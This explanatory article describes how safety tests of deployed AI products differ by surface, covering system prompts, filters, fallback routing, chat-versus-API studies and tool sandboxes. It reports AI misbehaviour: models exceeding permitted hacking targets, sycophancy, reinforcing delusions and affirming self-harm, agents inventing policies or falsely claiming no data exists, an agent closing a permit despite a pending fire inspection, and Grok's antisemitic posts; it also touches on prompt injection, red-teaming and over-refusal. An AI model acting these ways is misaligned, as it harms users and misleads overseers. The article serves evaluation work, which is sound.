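# Safety test suites for AI products as deployed

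## Product surfaces and the layers around a model

A company that develops a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually sells it in more than one form. The same model answers questions in a chat app, edits files in a coding agent, and runs in the help pages and internal tools of other firms. Those firms reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each way that people or programs reach the model is a product surface.

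Every surface surrounds the model with its own instructions, tools, stored information and filters. These, together with the model and its reasoning settings, make up the surface's deployment configuration at a given time. An operator is a company that builds a product on another developer's model and so writes part of the configuration itself.

### How a safety evaluation works

To run a safety evaluation, testers write a set of items, such as requests for help with a crime. They put each item to the system, often several times, because a language model's output is partly random and can differ between runs. A scorer then judges each result, and the failure rate is the share of results that fail. The scorer can be a person, a second language model working from a written rubric, or a program that checks for a definite outcome.

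Developers publish many of these results in a system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 includes a test of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Over the API, with no product instructions, Opus 5 gave a harmless response 96.34 percent of the time. Anthropic also tested sensitive but legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would pass the first test. Opus 5 refused 0.09 percent of these legitimate requests.

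Other tests take longer to run. Anthropic's policy experts test conversations by writing a persona, aims and tactics for a simulated user, whom another Claude model plays turn by turn. ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking skill, gives the model 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic allowed five attempts at each vulnerability, and a program checked how far every attempt got.

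The 96.34 percent figure is for the bare model, which testers call directly with a test prompt and no system prompt, tools, memory or added filters. Bare models are convenient to test because a script can send them thousands of items, no product update changes the conditions halfway through, and testers can compare rival developers' models on equal terms. OpenAI gave that last reason in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model. To compare Astra's behavior on computer tasks with that of competitors' models, OpenAI used a generic scaffold (software that splits up a task, calls tools and passes results along) without protections that users of its own products normally have. OpenAI also cautions that its published scores may differ slightly from ChatGPT's results because the system prompts and tools are different.

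Anthropic likewise ran its harmful-request tests without its production filters, but it also reported results for its chat app, whose instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that this pattern is common, with auditors mostly examining either the model in isolation or the finished application as a black box and overlooking the parts in between.

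### One message through a deployed product

Suppose an online pharmacy has built an assistant on a developer's API, and a customer asks it whether she can take two painkillers together.

The first step is routing, in which the product's software chooses which model will answer and how much reasoning it may do. The developer decides which options to offer, and the pharmacy chooses among them. The pharmacy's customer has no say, although a ChatGPT subscriber has some through her choice of plan. The operator's control varies by model. According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, an operator using either model can adjust the depth of reasoning but cannot turn reasoning off. A model's name also may not identify exactly which version is running. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differs slightly from the version in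 its API and coding agent.

The software then places a system prompt, the product's standing instructions, before the customer's message. The pharmacy might use it to tell the model to discuss only medicines it stocks and to send dosage questions to a pharmacist. A product's safety can depend heavily on this prompt. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 before release, it found that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and had room for improvement on child safety. It largely dealt with both problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat app. An operator that calls the same model through the API doesn't get that prompt and has to write its own.

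Memory is information that a product stores from earlier sessions and gives the model in later ones. If the customer mentioned a blood thinner last month, the software may add that fact to the model's input, and the safe answer changes with it. The developer may supply a memory tool, the operator decides whether to use it and what to keep, and the customer affects it through what she types and, where the product allows, deletes.

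The message next passes through the filtering layer, the classifiers and rules outside the model that block, change or redirect inputs and outputs. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter for Opus 5 has two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. This means the probe runs while the model is running rather than before it. A separate language model, trained for the task, then assesses whatever the probe flags, and the two verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Operators can add their own filters, and Anthropic lifts some blocks for security professionals it has vetted, but ordinary users can't change anything in this layer.

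A blocked request may be refused or sent to a different model, which is called fallback routing. Fable 5's API returns a blocked request as a technically successful response with a refusal label, so a test script that checks only for errors would count the refusal as an answer. The operator can then retry on another Claude model. For Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.8 as valid substitutes. Fallback also affects published scores. When OpenAI ran the later Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, it used Opus 5 wherever Fable refused, so the score reported for Fable includes answers from Opus 5.

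Developers can also modify a request without switching models. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic planned to modify certain queries about building frontier AI without telling the user, then reversed the decision within 48 hours after a strong public reaction.

If nothing blocks the message, the model produces a reply or a request to use a tool. The tool set is the outside functions a model may call in a product, such as web search, code execution or email. The model cannot open the pharmacy's database itself, so it writes a request. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there, perhaps through dozens of rounds. Operators have wide freedom in setting up tools. *GPT-6.2*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, lists web search, computer use, the operator's own functions and connections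 to outside services, and offers a choice of an isolated workspace hosted by OpenAI or by the operator. Users often decide which accounts to connect and which actions to approve. Each tool result also brings in text that neither the operator nor the customer wrote, and an attacker can plant instructions in it for the model to follow, which security researchers call prompt injection.

Filters can act again on the model's output. With Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers over the model's reasoning and actions and halts activity that looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, the task may then pause while the user reviews the action, whereas in the API it stops. Last, the product can change what the customer sees. Fable 5's API never returns the model's raw reasoning, and the operator chooses whether it returns a summary or no reasoning at all.

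These layers affect one another. Neumann and Singh illustrate this with a hypothetical mental health chatbot at a company. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classifier labels the combination a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply to the crisis. The passing complaint becomes a formal workplace report, although every component may have worked as its maker intended. Testing the language model alone could not reveal this fault.

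### The surfaces of one frontier model

A single set of weights can reach users through many routes, as Anthropic's strongest public model does. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. For this class of model, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) lists seven business surfaces, four of them tied to other companies' clouds. Two of those four are Amazon's, and AWS (2026) distinguishes them by who operates them and what comes with them. The details below date from June to November 2026.

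| Surface | Who uses it | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Adult consumers | Anthropic's own system prompt, including safety instructions |
| Claude Code | Programmers | A coding agent that works on the user's files and runs commands |
| Claude Enterprise | Organizations | Workplace features that administrators control; access to Claude Security, a code scanner running on Mythos 5.1 |
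| Claude Platform (Anthropic's API) | Operators | No system prompt unless the operator writes one; automatic fallback in beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Operators who pay through Amazon | Anthropic runs the service; automatic fallback in beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | Operators on Amazon's cloud | Data stays within AWS; Amazon's own filters (Guardrails) and document retrieval (Knowledge Bases); the operator sets up any fallback |
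| Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry | Operators on those clouds | The operator sets up any fallback |
| Mythos | Vetted organizations | Looser safeguards in cybersecurity or biology |

AWS (2026) notes that Fable 5.1 belongs to a category whose rules on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever a customer buys it. Retention affects safety because some misuse, such as the use of a business customer's stolen credentials, is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Retention terms can still differ between customers. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 set a 30-day retention period, but in September the company temporarily exempted eligible businesses while it built a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud.

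Configurations also change while the model stays the same. *Fable 5.2 billiger, Claude Data kommt ungefragt* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a new feature, Claude Data, would turn on automatically in Enterprise accounts on November 19 unless someone had saved a setting beforehand. Tests run on November 18 and November 20 could therefore cover different products.

OpenAI sells its models in much the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents both models for ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that all three received them on the same day. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, Enterprise administrators had to turn access on, and OpenAI planned less restrictive safeguards for security defenders through the Daybreak program.

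### Three questions a test can ask

A test can measure what the model can do, what it tends to do, or whether the safeguards work. Each of these needs a different configuration, and much confusion about safety results comes from treating a measurement of one as a measurement of another.

Evaluators remove safeguards when testing what a model can do, because blocked attempts would look like a lack of skill and make the score misleadingly low. Anthropic turned off its production safeguards for ExploitBench, where Opus 5 built 99 complete exploits. Some tests go further and use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training.

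Tests of tendency measure what a model does when the choice is left to it. OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic examined both ability and tendency in its work on automated influence campaigns. The helpful-only version of Opus 5 fell well short of the skill needed to run a campaign alone, while the fully trained version refused to take part. If a later model gained that skill, preventing such campaigns would depend on its refusals.

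Testers check whether safeguards hold by attacking them. In Anthropic's automated version, the attacker is a helpful-only model that has 400 calls to the protected model, is told when a filter has blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Anthropic also hired outside teams, including Trajectory Labs, which spent roughly 100 hours on Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards and completed one of the set tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. These results apply only to surfaces with the same filters.

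Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states which configuration each section covers. Anthropic tests Mythos to learn about underlying ability and Fable to learn what general users get. The labels still leave some doubt about Mythos 5.1's safeguards, since the card describes the model in one passage as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none.

A deployment-configured test suite measures tendencies and safeguards, and it tests the whole configuration. Testers enter each item where a user would type it, leave every layer running, and score what comes out, including any action the model takes through a tool. Neumann and Singh point out that testers who look only at the finished application can observe the outcome but not how it came about. Testers therefore also have to vary the system prompts, tools, memory and filters in a controlled way, so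 that they can link a change in the failure rate to a cause. They hold routing and reasoning settings fixed where they can, and record them with the date of each run.

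## How measured safety differs between chat products and APIs

Researchers outside an AI company can send the same prompts to a chat product and the matching API and compare the answers, but they cannot switch most of the chat product's layers on and off. Four groups published such comparisons in 2026, covering ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anthropic has made a narrower comparison, testing its models with and without its chat app's system prompt. Behavior differed in all five cases, but neither the chat products nor the APIs were consistently safer.

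### Bias, sycophancy and general knowledge

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they ran nine benchmarks on two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. Six of the benchmarks measure general knowledge and reasoning, and a seventh measures how reliably a model gets facts right. Only the other two come close to measuring safety: BBQ, which checks a model's answers for social stereotypes, and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

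Their software sent each question to the chat product and the API seconds apart, so a model update was unlikely to happen in between. They ran each question five times on each route and started a new conversation for every chat question. They turned off memory and tools, except for Gemini's web search, which could not be turned off, so they asked the model not to use it. They then stripped the formatting from the chat answers and scored both sets in the same way.

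Systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average over the API than in chat, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven did worse in chat, with gaps ranging from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). Chat results were also slightly less repeatable. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8 percent of the time in chat and 96.9 percent of the time over the API.

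The sycophancy test accounts for a good part of the average gap. It uses posts from people asking whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and pairs each post with a rewritten version that reverses who was in the wrong. A model that sides with the writer both times is agreeing with whoever asks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for 27 percent of the pairs over the API and 56 percent in chat. This difference of 28.4 points was the largest in the study. Across all seven systems, the gap on this test was 11.9 points, compared with an average of about 2.4 on the other eight benchmarks. Only GPT-5.3 Instant was less sycophantic in chat, and its difference of 3 points could be due to chance.

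Testing through chat instead of the API also changed which system scored higher. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant over the API (92.8 percent to 91.5) but lost to it in chat (90.8 to 93.9). The rank correlation between the API order and the chat order averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Several benchmarks lowered this average because they produced near-ties that a small change could reorder. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, a general knowledge test where every system scored about 92 to 96 percent over the API, and 0.96 on the factual test, where scores ran from about 12 to 63 percent. A buyer can learn little from the API ranking of two closely matched models, but a large difference probably carries over to chat.

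Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chat products by adding system prompts that people had extracted from the products and circulated online. Across the five systems for which they had prompts, the average absolute accuracy gap moved only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Repeatability fell from 97.2 percent to 95.4, close to the level in chat. Changing the settings that control randomness made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in one of eight trials. These results show that an outside tester can't rely on a prompt found online to correct an API score. They don't rule out an effect from the real prompts, because the circulated versions may have been incomplete or out of date.

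The results above come from tests with web search turned off as far as possible. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on ChatGPT's public website and through the API, with search on and off in each. The 401 questions came from BBQ and from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on safety topics. Running every question three times in each of the four conditions gave 4,812 responses.

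With search off, ChatGPT was less accurate than the API on BBQ (79.1 versus 81.9 percent) and SafetyBench (85.9 versus 88.5 percent). With search on, ChatGPT was slightly less accurate on BBQ but more accurate on SafetyBench (84.4 versus 80.6 percent). Only the SafetyBench differences were statistically significant. So a tester who used only the API could overstate ChatGPT's SafetyBench accuracy with search off, or understate it with search on.

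Encarnación and colleagues also checked whether random variation between runs could explain the gap. On SafetyBench without search, two API answers to the same question disagreed 4.3 percent of the time, two chat answers 8.2 percent, and an API answer and a chat answer 10.3 percent. The route therefore adds a little variation beyond ordinary randomness, but it affected sources much more. With search on, only 4 percent of the web pages cited for a question were cited by both routes, which matters when people use the product to look up medical or legal information.

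Wang's group and Encarnación's group both tested GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ, using the same API model name, and got opposite results. Chat scored 2.5 points higher than the API in Wang's tests and 2.8 points lower in Encarnación's. Wang's group used Enterprise accounts for chat, while Encarnación's used the site without logging in. The groups also drew different samples of questions, and their scores are about 10 points apart over the API and 15 in chat, which suggests that they phrased or graded the questions differently. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, and a gap of two or three points on one benchmark is weak evidence of a difference between chat and the API.

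### Delusional conversations and sensitive questions

Multiple-choice questions don't test the long personal conversations in which chatbots have reportedly done serious harm. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used 14 opening messages from the SpiralBench benchmark, most of which involve conspiracy theories, signs of mania or pseudoscience. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns. In the chat condition, research assistants copied and pasted every message between Kimi and ChatGPT.

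Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviors (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushing back, calming things down, steering to safer topics and referring the user to help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are averages per reply. Higher scores are worse in the first column and better in the second.

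| Model and route | Harmful behavior | Protective behavior |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT-4o, chat | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, chat | 2.26 | 3.22 |

For ChatGPT-4o, the API was clearly worse than the chat version. The API almost never referred the user to help, while the chat version did so about 40 times as often. The gap narrowed as conversations went on, and after about turn 15 both versions reinforced delusions and escalated at similar rates. A test that stopped after five turns would have found a much larger difference than exists late in a conversation.

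For ChatGPT-5, the chat version looked slightly worse than the API, but the evidence for this reversal is weak. The difference in harmful behavior is smaller than the standard error of either score, and the difference in protective behavior is a little under two standard errors. Each condition had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. It is safer to conclude that ChatGPT-4o behaved differently in the chat version and the API, and that ChatGPT-5 may not have.

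In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared how heavily replies were moderated in chat products and through APIs. In October 2025 they sent 100 sensitive questions and statements, on subjects such as religion, politics and crime, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the chat product and once through the API. Judges then decided which of the two replies was more moderated, for example because it added warnings or avoided the question. When asked about depictions of the prophet, Gemini's API gave detailed history, while its chat product included prominent content warnings in the reply.

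All three sets of judges found chat more moderated than the API, but by very different margins. The human judges picked chat as more moderated for 6 Gemini replies and the API for 4, and for ChatGPT the count was 3 to 1. GPT-4o's counts were 18 to 9 for Gemini and 18 to 13 for ChatGPT, while Claude Haiku 4.5's were 42 to 6 and 78 to 5. If chat and the API were equally moderated, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about one time in eight, and the human judges' counts are too small to show a difference. Among the judges, only Claude therefore provides strong evidence that chat is more moderated, and it agreed with the human judges on just 14 percent of ChatGPT's replies. A separate classifier, which graded each reply on its own, found 86 percent of ChatGPT's replies moderated in chat and 26 percent over the API, but for Gemini it found 78 percent moderated in chat and 89 percent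 over the API.

Before each statement, the researchers gave the model a short instruction saying that it was an expert at responding. Over the API they supplied this as a system prompt, but in chat it had to go in the user's message, beneath the product's own system prompt. Models can treat the two positions differently, which is another weakness in the design. The researchers also included no harmless questions, so it is unclear whether the extra moderation was useful caution or needless hedging.

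### Why the direction differs

The studies measure different things, and a chat product can do better than the API on one measure and worse on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a useful example because Anthropic and Wang et al. both tested it through the chat product and the API. The first four rows of the table come from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5, where the API column means the bare model, and the last row comes from Wang et al.'s sycophancy test.

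| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | API | Chat app | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to single harmful requests | 97.71% | 98.29% | Chat |
| Appropriate behavior in long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 74% | 82% | Chat |
| Appropriate behavior in long conversations about child safety | 92% | 85% | API |
| Refusals of legitimate requests | 0.40% | 0.91% | API |
| Pairs of posts where it did not side with both writers | 77.0% | 66.2% | API |

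Anthropic's margins of error overlap on suicide and self-harm and just touch on child safety, so those two rows are less certain than the others. Even so, the chat app appeared safer than the API on harmful requests but less safe on sycophancy, so the conclusion depends on which one a researcher studies. A possible explanation is that chat prompts contain safety instructions but also ask for a friendly tone, which may make the model more agreeable. But Wang's experiment with circulated prompts gives this idea little support, and nobody outside Anthropic can test it properly.

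Results also depend on when the API is tested. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results with SpiralBench's August results for the same prompts and API model name. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times more harmful than protective behavior, but by October it showed much more protective than harmful behavior. According to OpenAI's documentation, this model name points to whichever version ChatGPT is currently using, so the model behind it can change without notice. If they had compared ChatGPT's chat product with the August API results, the API would have looked worse for both models and they would have found no reversal.

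Some differences are deliberate. When Fable 5's filters flag a request in the chat app, the app automatically sends it to an Opus model and tells the user (Anthropic, 2026). The API blocks flagged requests by default. Anyone counting refusals on flagged topics would therefore find the API stricter. Lipphardt's group found the opposite for older products from other companies.

### Whether both routes serve the same model

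The main objection to all four studies is that outsiders can't confirm that the chat product and the API use the same checkpoint (saved version of the model). The researchers matched them using model names and the companies' documentation. If a company runs a slightly different version in its chat product, part of the gap comes from the model rather than the prompts, filters and tools around it. This happens, as with the two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

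Wang's results for GPT-5.4 Thinking show how hard it is to tell what causes a gap between API and chat scores. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the model scored 94 percent over the API and 75 percent in chat, and its chat results varied a lot from run to run. On HellaSwag, another commonsense test, the two scores were within a point of each other. Without WinoGrande, the model's simple average gap across benchmarks falls from about 5 points to 3.3. A different checkpoint, a different reasoning setting, or a product instruction that interferes with this type of question could produce such a pattern.

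Wang and colleagues also point out that GPT-5.4's chat gap is about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 over the API. They use this comparison to show that the gap is big enough to matter, but a gap of that size is also roughly what one would expect if the chat product sometimes ran another version. Rotating the tests across accounts revealed no sign that accounts were treated differently. However, every account within a provider was on the same plan, and hidden routing could affect them all.

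The objection makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust a chat product, because an API score fails to describe the product whether the cause is a filter or a different model. It matters a great deal when designing tests, though. If the surrounding layers cause the gap, testers could rebuild them around the API and get realistic results cheaply. If the checkpoints differ, they would have to test the product itself or get the developer to confirm which version it runs.

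### What Anthropic found on its own surfaces

A developer knows which checkpoint it is testing. Anthropic's 2026 system cards report results from the same safety tests on the bare model over the API and on the model with claude.ai's system prompt. The multi-turn columns below give the share of simulated conversations in which the model behaved appropriately from start to finish. Each cell shows the API result first, then the claude.ai result. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Anthropic's June card, and those for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 come from its July card.

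| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Refusals of legitimate requests | Multi-turn child safety | Multi-turn suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% / 98.79% | 0.35% / 0.49% | 89% / 96% | 61% / 85% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% / 98.51% | 0.01% / 0.49% | 88% / 96% | 58% / 96% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% / 99.20% | 0.59% / 1.54% | 88% / 96% | 63% / 90% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% / 98.54% | 0.09% / 0.47% | 86% / 99% | 69% / 90% |

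The claude.ai prompt improved every safety score in the table but also led to a few more unnecessary refusals. The effect was small on single requests and large in long conversations, particularly those about suicide and self-harm.

Scores on harmful requests have also been falling for models tested without the chat prompt. In Anthropic's September card, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67 percent over the API and 99.53 percent on claude.ai. The gap grew from 1.3 points for Opus 4.8 to 4.9 points for Fable 5.1, which fails about eleven times as often without the prompt as with it. On long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 scored 84 percent over the API and 100 percent on claude.ai. The trend is only approximate, because the models differ in size and Anthropic updates its tests between cards, but it is consistent with a developer fixing problems in the chat prompt faster than in training.

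Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's decline to its answers about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details, framed as harm reduction. Anthropic grades this test strictly and notes that many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use, so the failures in the 5.33 percent are not all equally serious.

These comparisons avoid the checkpoint problem but have other limits. Anthropic left its production filters off for the Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 tests on both routes, so the claude.ai column describes the model plus a near-final system prompt, not the complete product. The Opus 5 API figures also mix results with reasoning on and off, while claude.ai always has it on, so reasoning may explain some of that model's gap. Fable 5 always reasons on both routes, so its figures better isolate the system prompt's effect.

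Fable 5's published harmless rate on claude.ai rose from 98.51 percent in the June card to 99.54 percent in the September card, while its API rate stayed at 96.94 percent. Anthropic attributes changes of this kind to routine updates of its evaluations. All of these results predate *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November announcement of the upgraded models.

### What this leaves for API customers

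The difference matters most for Fable 5. The detailed results qualify Anthropic's summary that the claude.ai prompt largely dealt with the model's problems in handling suicide and self-harm.

Over the API, Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 58 percent of the long conversations on this subject, with a margin of error of 14 points. Mythos Preview, the earlier model, scored 70 percent with a margin of 13, so the decline is uncertain from the scores alone. But Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts and judged Fable 5 slightly weaker overall. It more often recommended substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute, and more often suggested diagnoses the user had not mentioned. Like Mythos Preview, it sometimes affirmed self-harm as a way of coping, or affirmed a user's reasons for avoiding professional help.

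With the updated claude.ai prompt, the score rose to 96 percent, well beyond the margins of error. The prompt reduced the first two problems and partly reduced the model's affirmation of avoiding help. It did less to stop the model from affirming self-harm as a way of coping, which Anthropic says it may have to address in training.

Operators must write their own prompts, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. They can learn little from the figures about how well their own versions would work. The 58 percent is for a model with no prompt, and the 96 percent is for one prompt written by the people who designed the test. The online pharmacy's assistant has a prompt about medicines and dosages, and its score could be between those figures, below both or above both. The operator could copy the relevant parts of the public claude.ai prompt,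 but would then have to check that they still work alongside the pharmacy's own instructions.

API customers still get the filters Anthropic applies in production. Anthropic reports that, for Fable 5.1, these filters also reduced some of the weaknesses it had found in long conversations. But they do not cover everything in the chat prompt, such as some basic information. The claude.ai prompt directs the model to a working helpline for people with eating disorders, while over the API Fable 5 may still name one that no longer exists.

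Operators can also choose to display summaries of the model's reasoning. In a small number of child safety tests, Fable 5's summaries contained sensitive material that its final answers had correctly left out. A test that scored only the final answers would miss this material. Anthropic advises operators to limit access to the summaries where users may include minors or people with bad intentions.

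An operator who runs only the quickest test, with single messages, could also miss the larger problem. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 gave a harmless response 99.34 percent of the time with no system prompt. The problem appeared only when Anthropic tested whole conversations.

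## Testing system prompts, tools and scaffolds

To measure what one layer contributes to safety, testers change only that layer and keep everything else constant, including the scorer. They alternate between configurations so that an unannounced update affects all of them. They also run one configuration twice to see how much the results differ by chance, because a gap between two configurations means little unless it is larger than the difference between those two runs.

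### System prompts

A suite needs at least four kinds of system prompt. The examples below assume that the online pharmacy's assistant is one of many products built on the model.

| Variant | What the testers send | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| None | The request with the system field left out | The model an operator gets before writing any instructions |
| Shipped | The exact text the product sends, including anything its software adds along the way | The product itself |
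| Typical operator | Several prompts like those customers write, such as the pharmacy's instruction to discuss only medicines it stocks | The spread across ordinary products |
| Permissive operator | The loosest prompt the developer's rules allow, perhaps one stating that all users are pharmacists who want no warnings | How much safety an operator can remove |

*RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biological research questions, omits the system field in its no-prompt condition. This is safer than sending an empty string, because software can treat the two differently. The test also includes a restrictive prompt that tells the model to refuse when in doubt. Each prompt should be tested in several wordings, so that testers don't mistake the effect of one phrase for the effect of a policy.

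Every harmful request in a test suite also needs a harmless counterpart. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt raised a model's refusal rate from 59.0 to 78.5 percent on unsafe requests, but also from 13.2 to 24.0 percent on safe requests that only looked dangerous. The model may have become better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones, or just more likely to refuse any request.

Psychologists separate these explanations with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and FA the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Then:

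d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Discriminability, d′, measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, c, measures its general reluctance to refuse. The *PsychoSafe* figures give a rise in d′ from only 1.34 to 1.50, while c falls from 0.44 to −0.04. If d′ had not changed, the same fall in c would still have raised correct refusals to about 76 percent. Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore came from the model refusing more readily.

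*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with prompts for eight policies, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification. Each policy had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a default for uncertain cases, and each version was worded three ways. Clearer prompts made models more likely to refuse (c, the measure of response bias, fell from 0.506 to 0.363) but barely changed how well they told safe from unsafe (d′ went from 2.36 to 2.41). Every model was more likely to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts. How well a model told safe from unsafe depended far more on the model than on the prompt.

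The evidence is weaker for the strongest models. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each for this analysis. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on 69 percent of a sample of these three models' responses. The analysis counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so it provides little evidence about the long conversations in which Anthropic's chat prompt made the most difference.

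Safety wording can also change the reasons a model gives. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), four tool-using models sometimes invented a privacy or security policy to explain why they had not returned a record. Adding safety language to the prompt made this more common in all four. Under a neutral prompt, they almost never invented a policy and tended instead to report falsely that no data existed. A scorer that counts any refusal as a success would pass the invented policies, so testers should check the stated reason against the product's real rules.

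### The Grok incident of July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI attributed the behavior to an update to "an upstream code path" made the night before. The update added deprecated instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts, and it stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI also described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok," in a sentence of the statement quoted by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

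xAI found the responsible lines by ablation, which means changing or removing parts of a system to see which of them matter. It identified three. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and another told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

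Outsiders can't check this account, and the deprecated lines may not have been the only cause. The US fact-checking site PolitiFact notes that xAI had also changed Grok's public system prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Musk announced at about the same time that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly," so the model itself may also have changed. But if xAI's explanation is right, the configuration alone made a working product harmful overnight.

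A test of the bare model could not have caught this, and a test with the published prompt might have missed it too, because the extra instructions came from elsewhere in the code. Testers need to capture the full text that the product's software sends to the model, and rerun a short set of test items whenever that text changes. They also need to put the items in realistic contexts. An instruction to match the tone of a thread may greatly change the answer to a neutral question posted under an extremist post, even if it has no effect when the tester asks the same question on its own.

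### Building a sandbox for tools

A model with tools can do harm without writing anything harmful, so testers have to record its actions. They obviously can't give it a real patient database to misuse. Instead they build a sandbox, an isolated copy of the product's tools with invented data behind them:

1. Copy each tool's name, description and parameters exactly, because the model chooses tools by reading this text.
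2. Put fake records behind the tools and plant recognizable markers in them, such as an invented patient's ID number, so that a program can detect a leak.
3. Make the tools remember changes. If the model deletes a file, a later search shouldn't find it.
4. Before any run, write code that defines which calls or end states count as failures.
5. Write a harmless version of each task, and start every run from a clean copy of the sandbox.

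*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated tools that track changes in this way. In one scenario, an assistant reviews a building permit. A summary lists all inspections as passed, but the underlying records show that a fire inspection is still pending. Another language model plays a user who presses the assistant to finish. In the run the paper describes, the assistant looks up the records and closes the permit anyway. The sandbox logs the forbidden call and the changed permit, and a judge model then reads the whole episode. Across 1,072 scenarios, the 12 agents tested behaved unsafely in 47.1 percent of episodes on average. Adding a warning about authority and safety to the prompt lowered the rate for most kinds of risk.

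Even a full transcript sometimes isn't enough to detect harm. A coding agent may install a software package that secretly sends passwords to an outside server, and the transcript will show only an ordinary installation. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses fake passwords and includes the receiving server in the sandbox, so that a program can check whether they arrived.

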